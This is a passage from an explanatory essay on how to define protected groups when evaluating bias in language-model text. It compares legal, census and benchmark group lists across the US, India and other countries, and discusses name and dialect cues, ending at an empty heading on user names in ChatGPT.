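# Defining protected groups for bias evaluation when text carries no demographic labels

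## Where group identity sits in generated text

Bias evaluation measures whether a computer system treats social groups unequally. These are usually protected groups, whose members share a trait, such as sex, religion or caste, on which law or ethics forbids unfair treatment. Researchers developed the methods for classifiers, which sort people into a few outcomes (hire or reject, lend or refuse), and the methods assume that each person's group is already recorded. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly produce free text with no fixed set of answers, such as stories, letters and advice. Researchers call this open-ended generation. The text comes with no record of anyone's group, and it is often unclear whose group should be recorded.

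### What a classifier audit has and a story lacks

New York City requires a yearly audit of software that screens job applicants, and the *Bias Audit* section of the Rules of the City of New York includes a worked example. In the example, the software selected 667 of 1,390 male applicants, a selection rate of 48%, and 555 of 1,181 female applicants, a rate of 47%. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.979, where 1.00 means equal rates. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, measured against white applicants, who had the highest selection rate of any racial group.

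All of this depends on a table with one row per person, a column for the group and a column for the outcome. The online chapter *Predicting Crime* describes such a table for COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. It has 7,214 rows, one per defendant, with age, sex and race beside the risk scores. In *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the city's law on these tools, bars auditors from using inferred group data. In its worked example, the auditor leaves 250 people of unknown sex or race out of the calculation and reports their number.

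Suppose a model receives the prompt "Write a short story about a surgeon" a hundred times. Each story's main character is the nearest thing to a row. The group column stays empty until somebody reads the text, and there is no outcome column, because nobody hired or rejected the surgeon and no correct answer exists. The men's selection rate in New York is 667 out of 1,390, but the stories have no selection rate because the model did not pick the surgeons from a pool of candidates. An applicant also has a sex before the software processes the application, whereas the model produces the surgeon's sex as part of the story.

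In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) examine thirteen standard fairness criteria and argue that none of them determines who ought to appear in such stories. Demographic parity, which requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, needs each person to have a group before the decision. Equalized odds compares people who have the same true outcome, so it also needs a true outcome for each person. "Fairness through unawareness" requires only that the system not use the protected trait as an input. The prompt contains no such trait, so even a model that wrote only male surgeons would pass. The argument covers prompts that leave the character's identity open. A prompt that specifies a group supplies some of the information these criteria need.

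### The user, the person described and the invented character

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study of OpenAI's own models, mentions Lakisha, who is using a chatbot to write a reference letter for Emily. Lakisha is the user, and Emily is the person the prompt describes. If Lakisha then asks for a story about a surgeon and the model writes about a Dr Okafor, Dr Okafor is a character the model has invented. Any of the three may belong to a protected group, and a fair result for one is no evidence about the others.

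Fairness to a user named Lakisha means that she gets as good an answer as anyone else who makes the same request. Eloundou and colleagues tested this by replaying users' opening messages under different stored names, looking for differences such as Mary being told to become a nurse and John a doctor. They found no significant difference in answer quality between genders, and harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of response pairs over random English prompts. The rate was highest on open-ended tasks such as story writing, where it exceeded 2% for the oldest model. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026), an audit of open models that answer library reference questions, instead uses a classifier to guess the patron's group from the reply alone. If the classifier does no better than chance, the wording differs little between groups, though one patron may still have received less accurate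 answers than another.

When a model writes a recommendation letter for Emily, she has an interest in how it portrays her. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment in which Wan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT and Alpaca write recommendation letters. The models more often described women as kind and great to work with, and men as experts and standouts.

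A fictional character such as Dr Okafor cannot be harmed, so any harm from the story falls on readers and on real people who share the traits that readers see in the character. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, using 500,000 short texts that five models generated from prompts about, for example, an American doctor who treats a patient. The prompts did not mention race, gender or sexual orientation, so any identities in the texts came from the models. In *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2024) advises evaluators to decide at the outset whether they are measuring discrimination against real people or bias in representations of people, because the two require different methods.

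### Group functions on the prompt and on the output

A group function takes a prompt or a text *x* and returns whether it belongs to a group *a*, or the probability that it does. The function is written *g*ₐ(*x*) and has a value of 0 or 1, or anything between if it is probabilistic. It can be a word list, a set of instructions for human annotators, or a second language model with a fixed labelling scheme. The choice affects more than simple counts. For example, multicalibration requires predictions of a given value to be right on average in every group of a chosen collection, so it cannot be defined until someone specifies the group functions.

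Prompt-side membership is group identity that the prompt sets for the user or for a person it describes, as with Lakisha and Emily. The evaluator usually writes the prompt and so knows which group it is meant to signal, but only cue experiments can show whether a name or dialect does signal that group. Output-side membership is group identity that appears only in the characters the model writes. The evaluator has to apply the function to the story to find Dr Okafor's group.

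With prompt-side membership the evaluator recovers the rows and the group column. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) gives the usual condition for two groups *G*′ and *G*″:

|*B*(*M*(*X* | *G*′)) − *B*(*M*(*X* | *G*″))| ≤ ε

Here *M*(*X* | *G*′) stands for the model's responses to prompts *X* when the group is *G*′, *B* is some statistic of those responses, and ε is the largest gap the evaluator will tolerate. *B* is difficult to define for text because statistics such as selection rates and average scores are calculated from numbers. The evaluator must first convert a reference letter into a number, for example by counting words that praise competence.

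Group membership is harder to establish in generated text, because it has to be measured from the text itself. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec, 2026) assumes an "oracle" function that puts every possible text into exactly one group. A keyword rule was enough for its Wikipedia-style biographies, with two genders. Stories rarely fit this assumption, since one may have six characters and another may never mention religion. Zheng and colleagues therefore allow their function to return "not mappable", and they report how often it returns a usable label separately from each group's share of the labelled characters. Usable labels were plentiful when their prompts required the model to state race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, but when the prompts left those traits out, gender was the only trait they could report for stories common to all six models.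 A count of zero Muslim surgeons may mean that a model avoids Muslim characters, or that its stories hardly ever mention religion.

A single test can use both kinds of membership. For example, Eloundou and colleagues consider a chatbot's tendency to give a story's protagonist the user's own gender. In that case, the user's group is the label for each row of data, and the character's group is the outcome. The names used for existing benchmarks don't reliably indicate which kind of membership they use. In *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) separate "counterfactual" datasets, which change only the identity terms or stereotypes in otherwise identical text, from "prompt-based" ones, which examine what the model writes, but a prompt-based dataset can also name the group in its prompts.

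### Who appears, and how they fare

Generated text can be unequal in how often members of a group appear and in how it treats those who do. Suppose two models each write a hundred stories about a surgeon, and an evaluator wants the stories to include equal numbers of women and men and to show them leading the operation equally often.

| | Women among 100 surgeons | Women who lead the operation | Men who lead the operation |
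|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Model B | 10 | 9 of 10 (90%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |

Model A passes on appearance and fails on treatment. Model B does the reverse, but ten women are too few to support much of a conclusion about its treatment of women. When a model leaves a group out, its treatment of that group is also hard to measure.

Vérine and colleagues prove a general version of the point about Model A. They measure a model's error by an f-divergence, a standard kind of distance between probability distributions, here those of real and generated texts. Their result covers the case where all groups have equal shares of the real texts. For any total error ε within the range the divergence allows, and any gap γ smaller than ε, there is a model with total error ε that reproduces the shares exactly but whose error on one group exceeds its error on every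 other group by at least γ. Matching shares therefore doesn't guarantee similar errors across groups, though this existence proof doesn't show that real models have such gaps.

In the experiments, small open models with one to four billion parameters wrote biographies, and outputs were then discarded until the proportions of men and women matched those in the Wikipedia data. Gaps between the genders still reached 25 percentage points in precision (roughly, how much of the generated text falls within the range of real biographies) and 15 points in recall (how much of that real range the model covers). In most cases, the women's biographies had higher precision and the men's had higher recall, which suggests that the models gave women plausible but less varied lives. However, because both measures compare the text with Wikipedia, a model that copied every slant in Wikipedia's biographies of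 women would still score well.

Overall shares can also fail to show which roles a group gets. Chen and colleagues asked ten models for story openings about people in 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation and model, and typically found women in 65% to more than 80% of the stories. They then ranked the occupations from most male to most female. For all ten models, the ranking matched people's stereotypes about the jobs better than it matched the actual US workforce. The rank correlations were 0.57 against 0.54 for GPT-4o, a slim margin, and 0.46 against 0.34 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the percentages may well have changed since, but raising the number of women had not removed the stereotype from the ranking. Some software measures representation and stereotyping separately for this reason. The Python package *FairLangProc* (2025) has one metric, Demographic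 Representation, that counts occurrences of a group's words, and another for stereotypical associations. With the first, a single long story full of "she" can outweigh several short ones about men.

Shieh and colleagues similarly separate omission, which concerns whether a group appears, from subordination and stereotyping, which concern how its members are treated. To study subordination, they wrote half of their prompts to include a dominant and a subordinate character, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one, and looked at which identities the models assigned to each role.

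### Identity with nobody behind it

Real people have a self-identified identity, the group they say they belong to, and a perceived identity, the group others take them to belong to. Bogen reports that experts strongly recommend self-identified data for measuring disparities, since guesses misclassify people in harmful ways. Perceived identity also matters, because a host who turns away a guest over race acts on the race they perceive. Airbnb therefore used guests' perceived race to study hosts' acceptance rates.

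Text adds cued identity, which is the group that a name, pronoun, dialect, ritual or explicit label signals. Emily has all three kinds of identity, and they may differ. Her name may suggest one group to a reader while she would name another, and an evaluator could in principle ask her which.

An evaluator cannot ask an invented character such as Dr Okafor which groups they belong to. As Zheng and colleagues put it, "No invented character has a ground-truth demographic identity". If the evaluator asks the model afterwards what the character's religion is, the reply is more generated text, and a second request could bring a different answer. A character who declares "I am a Dalit" within the story provides a very good explicit cue, but there is no person whose self-description it could get right or wrong. The same holds when the model fills in a form. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der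 Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) collected over 1.5 million invented workers in a format with fields for gender and ethnicity, so the evaluator does not have to guess from names. But the form forces an ethnicity onto characters who might have had none in an ordinary story.

An evaluator can measure either what the text states or what readers will perceive, and the results can differ sharply. For example, a story might feature a surgeon called Priya without mentioning her ethnicity. Zheng and colleagues accept only explicit evidence and forbid inference from names, so they would label her ethnicity as not mappable. Shieh and colleagues use name-based inference and would count her largely as Asian. Their reason is that names can trigger stereotypes in readers without any explicit label, which seems right if the concern is the effect on readers. That effect depends on who is reading, though,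 since a surname that signals caste to a reader in Chennai may mean nothing to one in Chicago.

### The order of an evaluation

The evaluator first chooses the groups. In Bogen's account, this means choosing the traits, then the categories within each trait, and then how far to merge small categories. The evaluator then decides whether to signal those groups in the prompt or identify them in the output, depending on whether the concern is the user, a person described, or an invented character.

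The labels then need checking against human judgement, because a label for an invented character is correct only if it agrees with what careful readers find in the text. Chen and colleagues labelled 3,000 stories by hand and found that their automatic method, which guessed gender from the character's name, matched the hand labels 98.77% of the time.

Sample size comes after that, because it depends on how rare the groups are and how noisy the labels are. Thirty stories per prompt, the number Zheng and colleagues used, can reveal a large skew between women and men. But if a group makes up 2% of a model's characters, thirty stories have about a 55% chance of including no one from that group. New York lets auditors leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data.

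The last step is to compare the output with a standard. For treatment, evaluators can compare the groups with each other, as in the surgeon table. Appearance needs a reference distribution, a set of group shares to compare with the output, and the choice of reference can reverse the conclusion. Zheng and colleagues had six models each invent a US chief executive thirty times, and between 77% and 100% of each model's characters were women. Women are 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of the population. A model that dropped from 77% to 50% would match the population but still overstate women's share of chief executives by about half.

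In practice, the available comparison data often limits which groups an audit can assess. Van der Linden and colleagues compared their invented workers with US labour statistics. Those statistics have no figures for non-binary people or for combinations such as Black women, so the researchers could not assess either.

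## Choosing which groups to count in a given country

An evaluator can find a list of groups in five places: official statistics, anti-discrimination law, existing benchmarks, the communities concerned, and patterns in data. Each leaves out different people, and a list that works well in Chicago can miss most of the groups that matter in Chennai.

### The grounds that five legal systems name

Law is the usual place to start, since legislators have already argued over which traits deserve protection. The main US statute on employment discrimination lists five such traits, which lawyers call grounds: race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the statute, counts pregnancy, sexual orientation and gender identity as part of sex in its fact sheet *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (2024). Other US statutes cover disability,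 genetic information, and age for people 40 and over.

The *Fundamental Rights* chapter of India's Constitution prohibits discrimination on five grounds, which are religion, race, caste, sex and place of birth. It adds descent and residence for public jobs, and language for admission to state-funded schools. A separate article abolishes "untouchability", the treatment of people from the lowest castes as polluting. The five grounds are unchanged in UN Women's *Constitution of India 1949, as amended to 2023*.

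Article 21 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights (2016) has a much longer list, which includes property, political opinion and membership of a national minority. South Africa's *Promotion of Equality and Prevention of Unfair Discrimination Act* (2000) includes HIV/AIDS status, and it protects people whom others merely believe to have the virus. Of the five texts, only Kenya's constitution lists dress (Kenya Law Reform Commission, *Equality and freedom from discrimination*).

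| Ground | US (Title VII) | India | EU | South Africa | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, religion, sex | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Caste | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Social origin or birth | – | descent, place of birth | yes | yes | yes |
| Language | – | school admission | yes | yes | yes |
| Age, disability | – | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Sexual orientation | as part of sex | – | yes | yes | – |
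| Health | – | – | genetic features | HIV/AIDS status | health status |
| Marital status | – | – | – | yes | yes |
| Property | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Dress | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Open to further grounds | – | – | yes | yes | yes |

The table follows the wording of these texts, so it can leave out groups that the law protects. The supreme courts of India and Kenya have both read "sex" to include sexual orientation, and a separate Indian statute covers disability. Caste, property and dress each appear in only one column. A lawyer in Germany might argue that caste discrimination falls under social origin or birth, but an evaluator who works from the EU list is unlikely to think of testing for it.

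Evaluators could borrow the test in South Africa's act for accepting unlisted grounds. A ground qualifies if discrimination based on it perpetuates systemic disadvantage, undermines human dignity, or harms people's enjoyment of their rights about as seriously as discrimination on a listed ground. The complainant has to establish one of these effects. Discrimination on a listed ground counts as unfair unless the respondent proves otherwise.

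The choice of groups depends heavily on which jurisdictions' laws the evaluator consults. In *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted nine traits by how widely the law recognises them. They classed recognition as "broad" for seven, including race, religion and disability, and "narrow" for socioeconomic status and physical appearance. Their examples were laws from the US, the UK, the EU, France and Berlin. Caste is in neither tier, although the constitution of India, the world's most populous country, names it.

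### Census categories

After choosing grounds such as race and religion, an evaluator still has to choose which races and religions to count. A census supplies categories, and its population shares can serve as a reference distribution. In the US, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House agency, sets the racial categories. OMB's *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* sets a minimum of seven: White, Black or African American, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, Middle Eastern or North African, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and American Indian or Alaska Native. OMB describes them as "socio-political constructs" and does not claim they have a biological basis.

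These categories change with politics and with the answers people give. In 1997, OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive 15* split "Asian or Pacific Islander" into two categories. OMB (2024) then added a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, whom agencies had previously counted as white. It also merged the question on Hispanic origin into the question on race. According to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), the racial data had become imprecise because so many Latinos were choosing "Some other race".

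The 2024 categories may never reach a census form. Agencies have until September 2029 to adopt them, and the trial run for the next census, which ended in August 2026, still used the 2020 questions. In September the Census Bureau (2026) proposed a rule under which the count "should be colorblind". The 2030 forms would have no question on race or ethnicity, and the bureau could not add one on sexual orientation. Michigan Public expects legal challenges, and Congress has the final say. If the plan goes through, an evaluator who takes groups only from the census will leave race off the US list, even though racism will still exist.

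A census also misses groups that its forms don't ask about. The 2020 US census recorded sexual orientation only through couples who lived together, so a single gay man was not counted as gay. Indian censuses have counted the most disadvantaged castes and the tribes as two large groups, but none since 1931 has counted every caste. The government has said the census due in 2027 will do so.

### One label, different people

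A broad label such as "Asian" can hide unequal treatment of the groups within it. In *Name of Thrones*, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, only a student's name and asked it to predict the student's school maths score. They built 5,000 names for each of five groups. The average prediction for boys was 87.8 with Chinese names, 85.6 with Indian names, 84.7 with white names, 82.2 with Hispanic names and 79.2 with Thai names.

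A US form would class the Chinese, Indian and Thai students all as Asian, although they include both the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked groups. The mean of their three averages is 84.2, half a point below the white average, so an audit with a single Asian category would miss this gap and report near equality. The model's pay suggestions for research assistants followed a similar pattern, at $20.40 an hour for men with Chinese names and $17.90 for men with Thai names.

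The size of these gaps is less certain. In the paper's second set of maths predictions, which also covers students with Western first names and Asian or Hispanic surnames, the gap between boys with Chinese and Thai names is 5.3 points instead of 8.6, and the gap between white and Thai names is 0.4 points instead of 5.5. A five-point difference within the "Asian" category is still large, which supports splitting it, but the evidence that Thai names come last is weaker.

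Evaluators who want to split the Asian category can use the set of names described in Evidence for Action's *Enabling disaggregation of Asian American subgroups*. The names come from more than 300,000 Wikidata entries, and researchers can use them to estimate membership of six groups: Asian Indian, Chinese, Filipino, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese. The six do not include Thai, so an evaluator who used these groups would still have missed the lowest scores in *Name of Thrones*.

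The same label can also cover different groups in different countries. In Britain, "Asian" usually suggests people with roots in India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, whereas Americans tend to think first of East Asians. South Africa's Employment Equity Act of 1998 defines "black people" as Africans, Coloureds (a South African category, mostly of mixed ancestry) and Indians. A woman from an Indian family in Durban is therefore black under that act but would be Asian on a US form. India's constitution counts Sikhs, Jains and Buddhists as Hindus for the purpose of opening temples to all castes, though few Sikhs would accept that description of their religion.

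Datasets also disagree about which category a group belongs in. Majumdar and colleagues found that one English dataset labeled bias against Arabs as racial and another labeled it as religious, at a time when US agencies counted Arabs as white. The researchers chose to label bias against Arabs as racial and bias against Jews as both racial and religious. Without a rule like this, two evaluators could report different amounts of religious bias in the same texts.

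### How benchmarks fix the list

Many evaluators use the groups in a benchmark they download instead of drawing up their own list. Zhang and colleagues found that most fairness datasets are only in English. Crowdworkers' backgrounds can also affect the datasets they write. All twelve datasets that Majumdar and colleagues combined cover gender, and three cover only gender.

Two older benchmarks for open-ended generation show how a list of groups can shrink in use. BOLD (Dhamala et al., 2021) consists of sentence openings from Wikipedia for a model to continue. They concern professions, genders, races, religions and political ideologies, and its four racial groups are all American. HolisticBias (Smith et al., 2022) puts about 600 descriptions of people into sentence templates. The descriptions cover thirteen dimensions, including disability, body type, nationality and religion.

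Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, used both benchmarks to test whether a training method that limits what a model can memorise also changes its bias. They compared one small model trained this way with two ordinary ones. They kept only four of the benchmarks' groups, comparing men with women and Black people with white people.

One reason is that the study measured "regard", or how favourably a text portrays a group, with a classifier trained only on gender and race. It also scored the continuations for sentiment and toxicity, which have no such limit, but only for the same two pairs. The study does cover religion and disability, but only in tests where the model rates ready-made sentences or picks from fixed answers. Two pairs may well be enough to show that a training method changes something, but they cannot support a general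 statement about bias in free text. A reader who sees HolisticBias in the methods section could easily assume that the free-text results include disability and religion.

### What changed when BBQ crossed borders

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ, is a 2022 multiple-choice test written for the US. A typical item describes two people from different groups, and the model must choose which one did something bad without enough information to tell. The right answer is that nobody can know, and a model that picks the stereotyped person shows bias. BBQ covers age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race, religion, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation, plus two combinations of these nine categories.

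Researchers in other countries soon found that translation was not enough. For KoBBQ (2024), Jin and colleagues sorted the original items into those that worked in Korea unchanged, those that needed a different target group, and those they had to drop. They also added four categories: region of origin within Korea, family structure, educational background and political orientation. Huang and Xiong's Chinese version, CBBQ (2023), has a category for household registration, the *hukou* system that ties access to schools and services to a person's official home town. EsBBQ (Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues, 2025) adds the regions of Spain, and BharatBBQ (Tomar and colleagues, 2025) includes caste and covers eight languages spoken in India.

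PakBBQ (Hashmat and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for Pakistan, includes regional affiliation and the formality of a person's language among its eight categories, but not sexual orientation. Gay Pakistanis almost certainly face prejudice, since same-sex relations are a crime there. Adapting a benchmark to a country can add groups that outsiders overlook, but it can also leave out groups that people in that country avoid discussing.

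### Asking communities, and looking for patterns

People who belong to a group often know distinctions that officials and researchers miss, and the push for more detail in the US standard came partly from such people. The Asian American civil rights group Advancing Justice – AAJC had recommended that OMB require agencies to collect more than the minimum, and it welcomed that requirement in *OMB Publishes Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*. Communities without advocates in Washington have less chance of getting their categories onto a form.

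*FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025) introduces INDIC-BIAS, an Indian benchmark that covers 85 identities: 30 regional groups, 24 castes, 19 tribes and 12 religions. Twenty-two annotators from different regions, languages and communities wrote down stereotypes they knew from their own lives. Five sociologists then removed neutral statements, such as "Sikhs wear turbans", and kept those that affect how people are seen and treated, leaving about 20 stereotypes per identity.

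Each of the benchmark's 20,000 scenarios has a blank for an identity. In one, an employee who keeps arriving late asks for advice, and the evaluator fills the blank with "Telugu" and then with another group to compare the replies. Anyone can add a group missing from the benchmark's list by writing it in the blank.

The annotators supplied the stereotypes, but the researchers chose the 85 identities they considered most prominent. India recognises more than 730 tribes, and the benchmark leaves out over 97% of them. A small tribe may well face different prejudices from a prominent one.

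An evaluator can also start without a list of groups, run a model on many kinds of input, and see where the output gets worse. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo mention one such study, by Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), which tested 600 surnames and found that those of long-established families affected how models judged wealth and intelligence in the US and Thailand. None of the five legal texts lists people without such a surname as a group, although "birth" comes close. This method finds only patterns present in the data, so it will usually miss groups that seldom appear in text. A search through hundreds of possible groups will also turn up some gaps by chance, so the evaluator needs to confirm each one on a fresh sample.

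### Does the US list carry over?

In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Sambasivan and colleagues make the best-known argument against applying US groups to other countries. They interviewed 36 researchers and activists and examined how organisations were using AI in India. They argue that fairness research took its groups from US law and the US history of race, while in India caste, religion, class and ethnicity play much of the role that race plays in the US.

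In their view, replacing race with caste would not be enough, because the methods also assume that records describe people accurately. Many Indians, especially women and the poor, leave few digital traces, and several members of a family may share one phone, so a row in a dataset may not correspond to a person. The methods also assume that courts, journalists and campaigners are ready to act on what an audit finds.

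The point about records applies differently to generated text, which has no record for each person. People who leave few digital traces are still harmed, because a model has less text by them to learn from and relatively more by others about them. The point about groups applies directly, and the national versions of BBQ support it, since each needed more than a translation of the original categories. But gender, religion and disability recur on nearly every list in this section. The argument therefore supports adding some traits and redrawing the categories within others, but not starting from nothing.

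Evaluators can use different groups in different countries and still compare models, as long as they test every model on the same groups within each country. They can rank the models for India using the Indian list, then rank them for the US using the US list. This answers the common objection that models can be compared only if everyone uses the same list. OMB gives a similar reason for its seven categories, which exist to make data from different agencies comparable.

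With separate lists, one model can't be compared across countries. If a model's gap on caste is 6 points in India and its gap on race is 4 points in the US, those figures don't show where it is fairer. A common list only partly solves this. Christians are a majority in the US and a small minority in India, so comparing them with Muslims means something different in each country. A coarser common list also hides more differences within groups. A table that ranked models on "Asian" against "white" would have given GPT-4o-mini's maths predictions a good score, even though they were more than eight points lower for Thai names than for Chinese names.

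OMB requires agencies to collect detailed categories by default, but these must add up to its seven broad ones. This suggests a workable compromise for evaluators, who can use the same prompts in every country for a short core list, such as gender, age and disability, and add a national list. Caste categories can't be combined into broader US ones in this way, because the US list has no category that covers caste.

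### A list for a writing assistant in India and the US

Suppose a company offers one assistant in both countries, and people use it for job applications, reference letters, advice and stories. A reasonable list might look like this:

| Trait | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | women, men, transgender and third-gender people | women, men, transgender and non-binary people |
| Age, disability, sexual orientation | included | included |
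| Religion | Hindu, Muslim, Christian, Sikh, Buddhist, Jain, tribal religions, none | Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Sikh, Buddhist, none |
| Caste and tribe | four legal categories, with some local castes below them | a small test among Indian Americans |
| Race and ethnicity | people from the North East, under region | seven minimum categories, with Asian and Hispanic split |
| Region and language | about ten groups | omitted |

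Gender, disability and sexual orientation are on both lists because statutes or court rulings protect them in both countries. Age has weaker legal support in India, but it would pass South Africa's test and belongs to the shared core. The US census has no good figures for sexual orientation. An evaluator would need such figures to judge whether gay characters appear as often as they should, but not to compare the advice that gay and straight users receive.

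The religious groups to count differ by country. A general audit in India does not need a separate category for Jews, who are few there, but a US audit does because antisemitism is a long-standing concern. Sikhs are also few in the US, but Americans have attacked Sikhs whom they mistook for Muslims, so perceived identity is a reason to include them. In India, Sikhs, Buddhists and Jains are counted separately from Hindus, even though the constitution's clause on temples groups them together.

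For caste, the evaluator can begin with the Indian government's categories: Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes, Other Backward Classes and the remainder, called General. Each category contains many *jatis*, the local castes that people marry within and recognise by name. So the list also needs a few jatis from each region where the assistant has many users, and people from that region should choose them. US employment law does not name caste, but Seattle banned caste discrimination in 2023, and Indian Americans will use the same assistant. A small US test takes little extra work once the Indian prompts exist. It can compare Dalits, whose castes others once treated as untouchable, with people from dominant castes.

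The US racial list keeps Middle Eastern or North African as a separate category, even though the census may never use it, because people can be prejudiced against Arabs whether or not the census counts them separately. "Asian" splits into the six groups for which name data exist, plus Thai. "Hispanic" needs at least a separate line for Afro-Latinos, since some researchers fear that the merged question on race and ethnicity will obscure them in the statistics. Each split adds text to generate and check, so the evaluator can leave two subgroups together unless there is evidence, or good reason to suspect, that a model treats them differently.

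India's constitution names race, but the US categories would put nearly all Indians in one group, so region is more useful there. The ten or so regional groups should include the largest language communities, migrants from poorer states such as Jharkhand, and people from the North East, whom other Indians often abuse over their looks. In one scenario, Nawale and colleagues pair North Eastern and Jharkhandi migrant workers to test whether a model associates one group with village life and the other with low intelligence. Americans rarely face comparable stigma over their home state, and the subgroups of "Asian" and "Hispanic" already cover national origin.

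Several grounds from the legal table stay off both lists. Genetic features almost never appear in letters or stories. HIV status rarely does either, though a company that sold the same model for medical advice would have to include it. Dress is not listed separately because a headscarf or turban is treated here as a cue for religion. Political opinion is a ground in the EU but is on neither country's list, and a separate test of political slant would suit it better. Property and class are harder to leave out because in India they overlap heavily with caste. The evaluator can give the people in each pair of prompts the same job and income, so that a gap between a Dalit and a Brahmin applicant can't be explained by a guess that one of them is poorer.

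## Signalling a group in the prompt

Once evaluators have a list of groups, they need a way to signal each one in a prompt. The standard method for signalling the group of a user, or of a person described in the prompt, is to keep the request the same and change only the cue that indicates the person's group.

An evaluator can ask a writing assistant for a cover letter for a nursing job with a note that the user's name is Lakisha, ask again with the name Emily, and compare the letters. A model's replies to the same prompt vary, so each version needs many runs. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used this design on employers in a 2004 experiment, which Eloundou and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their own. They sent out fictitious job applications, and those with white-sounding names such as Emily got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names such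 as Lakisha.

For a request *x* and a cue *c*, the shift that the cue causes is

*d*(*x*, *c*) = *B*(*M*(*x* with *c*)) − *B*(*M*(*x*))

where *M* gives the model's replies and *B* turns them into a number. The gap between two groups is the average shift under one group's cue minus the average shift under the other's. The no-cue term cancels in that subtraction, which is useful because adding any cue at all can change the replies. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, had seven models judge whether the authors of Reddit posts had behaved badly. Every kind of cue lowered the models' agreement with Reddit's own verdicts, by up to seven percentage points. An evaluator who compared Lakisha with a nameless user could mistake that general effect for racial bias.

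### What each kind of cue can signal

| Cue | Example | Can signal | Misses or blurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | "I am a Dalit woman" | any group that has a name | how people usually write |
| Name | a stored note that the user's name is Tyrone | gender, some races and religions | non-binary gender, age, class |
| Dialect | a request in African American English | region, some ethnic groups | members who write the standard language |
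| Earlier conversation | last week's chat about job hunting | interests, fluency in English | most other traits |
| Cultural practice | "Person A prays namaz" | religion, some castes | race, members who don't follow the practice |

Only explicit labels can signal every group on a list. Changing "Black" to "white" also alters just one word and keeps the prompt's length and style the same. But people seldom state their race before asking a question, and a model may treat the statement as a request for a tailored answer. Weeber and colleagues suggest this explains why results differed so much between cues across their 24 combinations of a task and a trait. Answers differed significantly between groups in 20 combinations when the user stated the trait, in nine when the cue was real earlier conversations, and in only one when it was a name in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model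 receives before the user's message.

Researchers have long used names to signal a group, but each name carries several traits at once. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Sameer, which signals a Hindu in some communities and a Muslim in others. Evaluators who classify the names in a model's stories face the same ambiguity. No first name reliably marks its owner as non-binary. Weeber and colleagues tried to signal a non-binary persona with names that could not be tied to either men or women in North Carolina's voter records. They then relabelled the persona "unisex", because an ambiguous name doesn't show that someone is non-binary. A stated pronoun is a more direct cue but has its own difficulties.

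Dialect changes the request itself, so it can alter formality and apparent education along with group identity. Its effects also vary from place to place. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) gave ten models descriptions of two writers, one of whom wrote in a dialect such as Bavarian. In one task, the model decided which writer should visit a careers stall hiring psychiatrists and which should visit one hiring farmworkers. Across all such decisions, naming the dialect gave significantly different results from showing text in it in 52 of 60 comparisons, and naming it produced more stereotyped choices in 88% of those 52. Earlier American research on race had found less bias from labels than from dialect. Bui and colleagues note that safety work concentrates on racism and sexism and largely overlooks dialect, which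 may explain the difference.

They also checked whether the models were simply reacting to text that looked full of mistakes. They distorted about half the words in standard German passages and repeated their word-association test, in which models match adjectives to the two writers. Real dialect produced more bias than the garbled text on every trait except friendliness.

Evaluators who use dialect as a cue also need to check that people associate it with the intended group. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check for Straattaal, an urban variety of Dutch spoken in the Netherlands, with many words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. The 83 Dutch speakers in the analysis strongly associated its vocabulary with people from a migration background, and so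 did many of the models. An evaluator could therefore use these words with some confidence as a cue for migration background, but not for a specific origin such as Moroccan descent.

Earlier conversation is the most natural cue, since every message after the first already comes with some. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) argues that swapping names misses the identity people convey through how they write. But a single conversation may convey little. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a large open model, to guess seven traits of the users behind about 7,500 real conversations. For only two traits, gender and English proficiency, did the model do better than always guessing the most common group.

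### User names in ChatGPT

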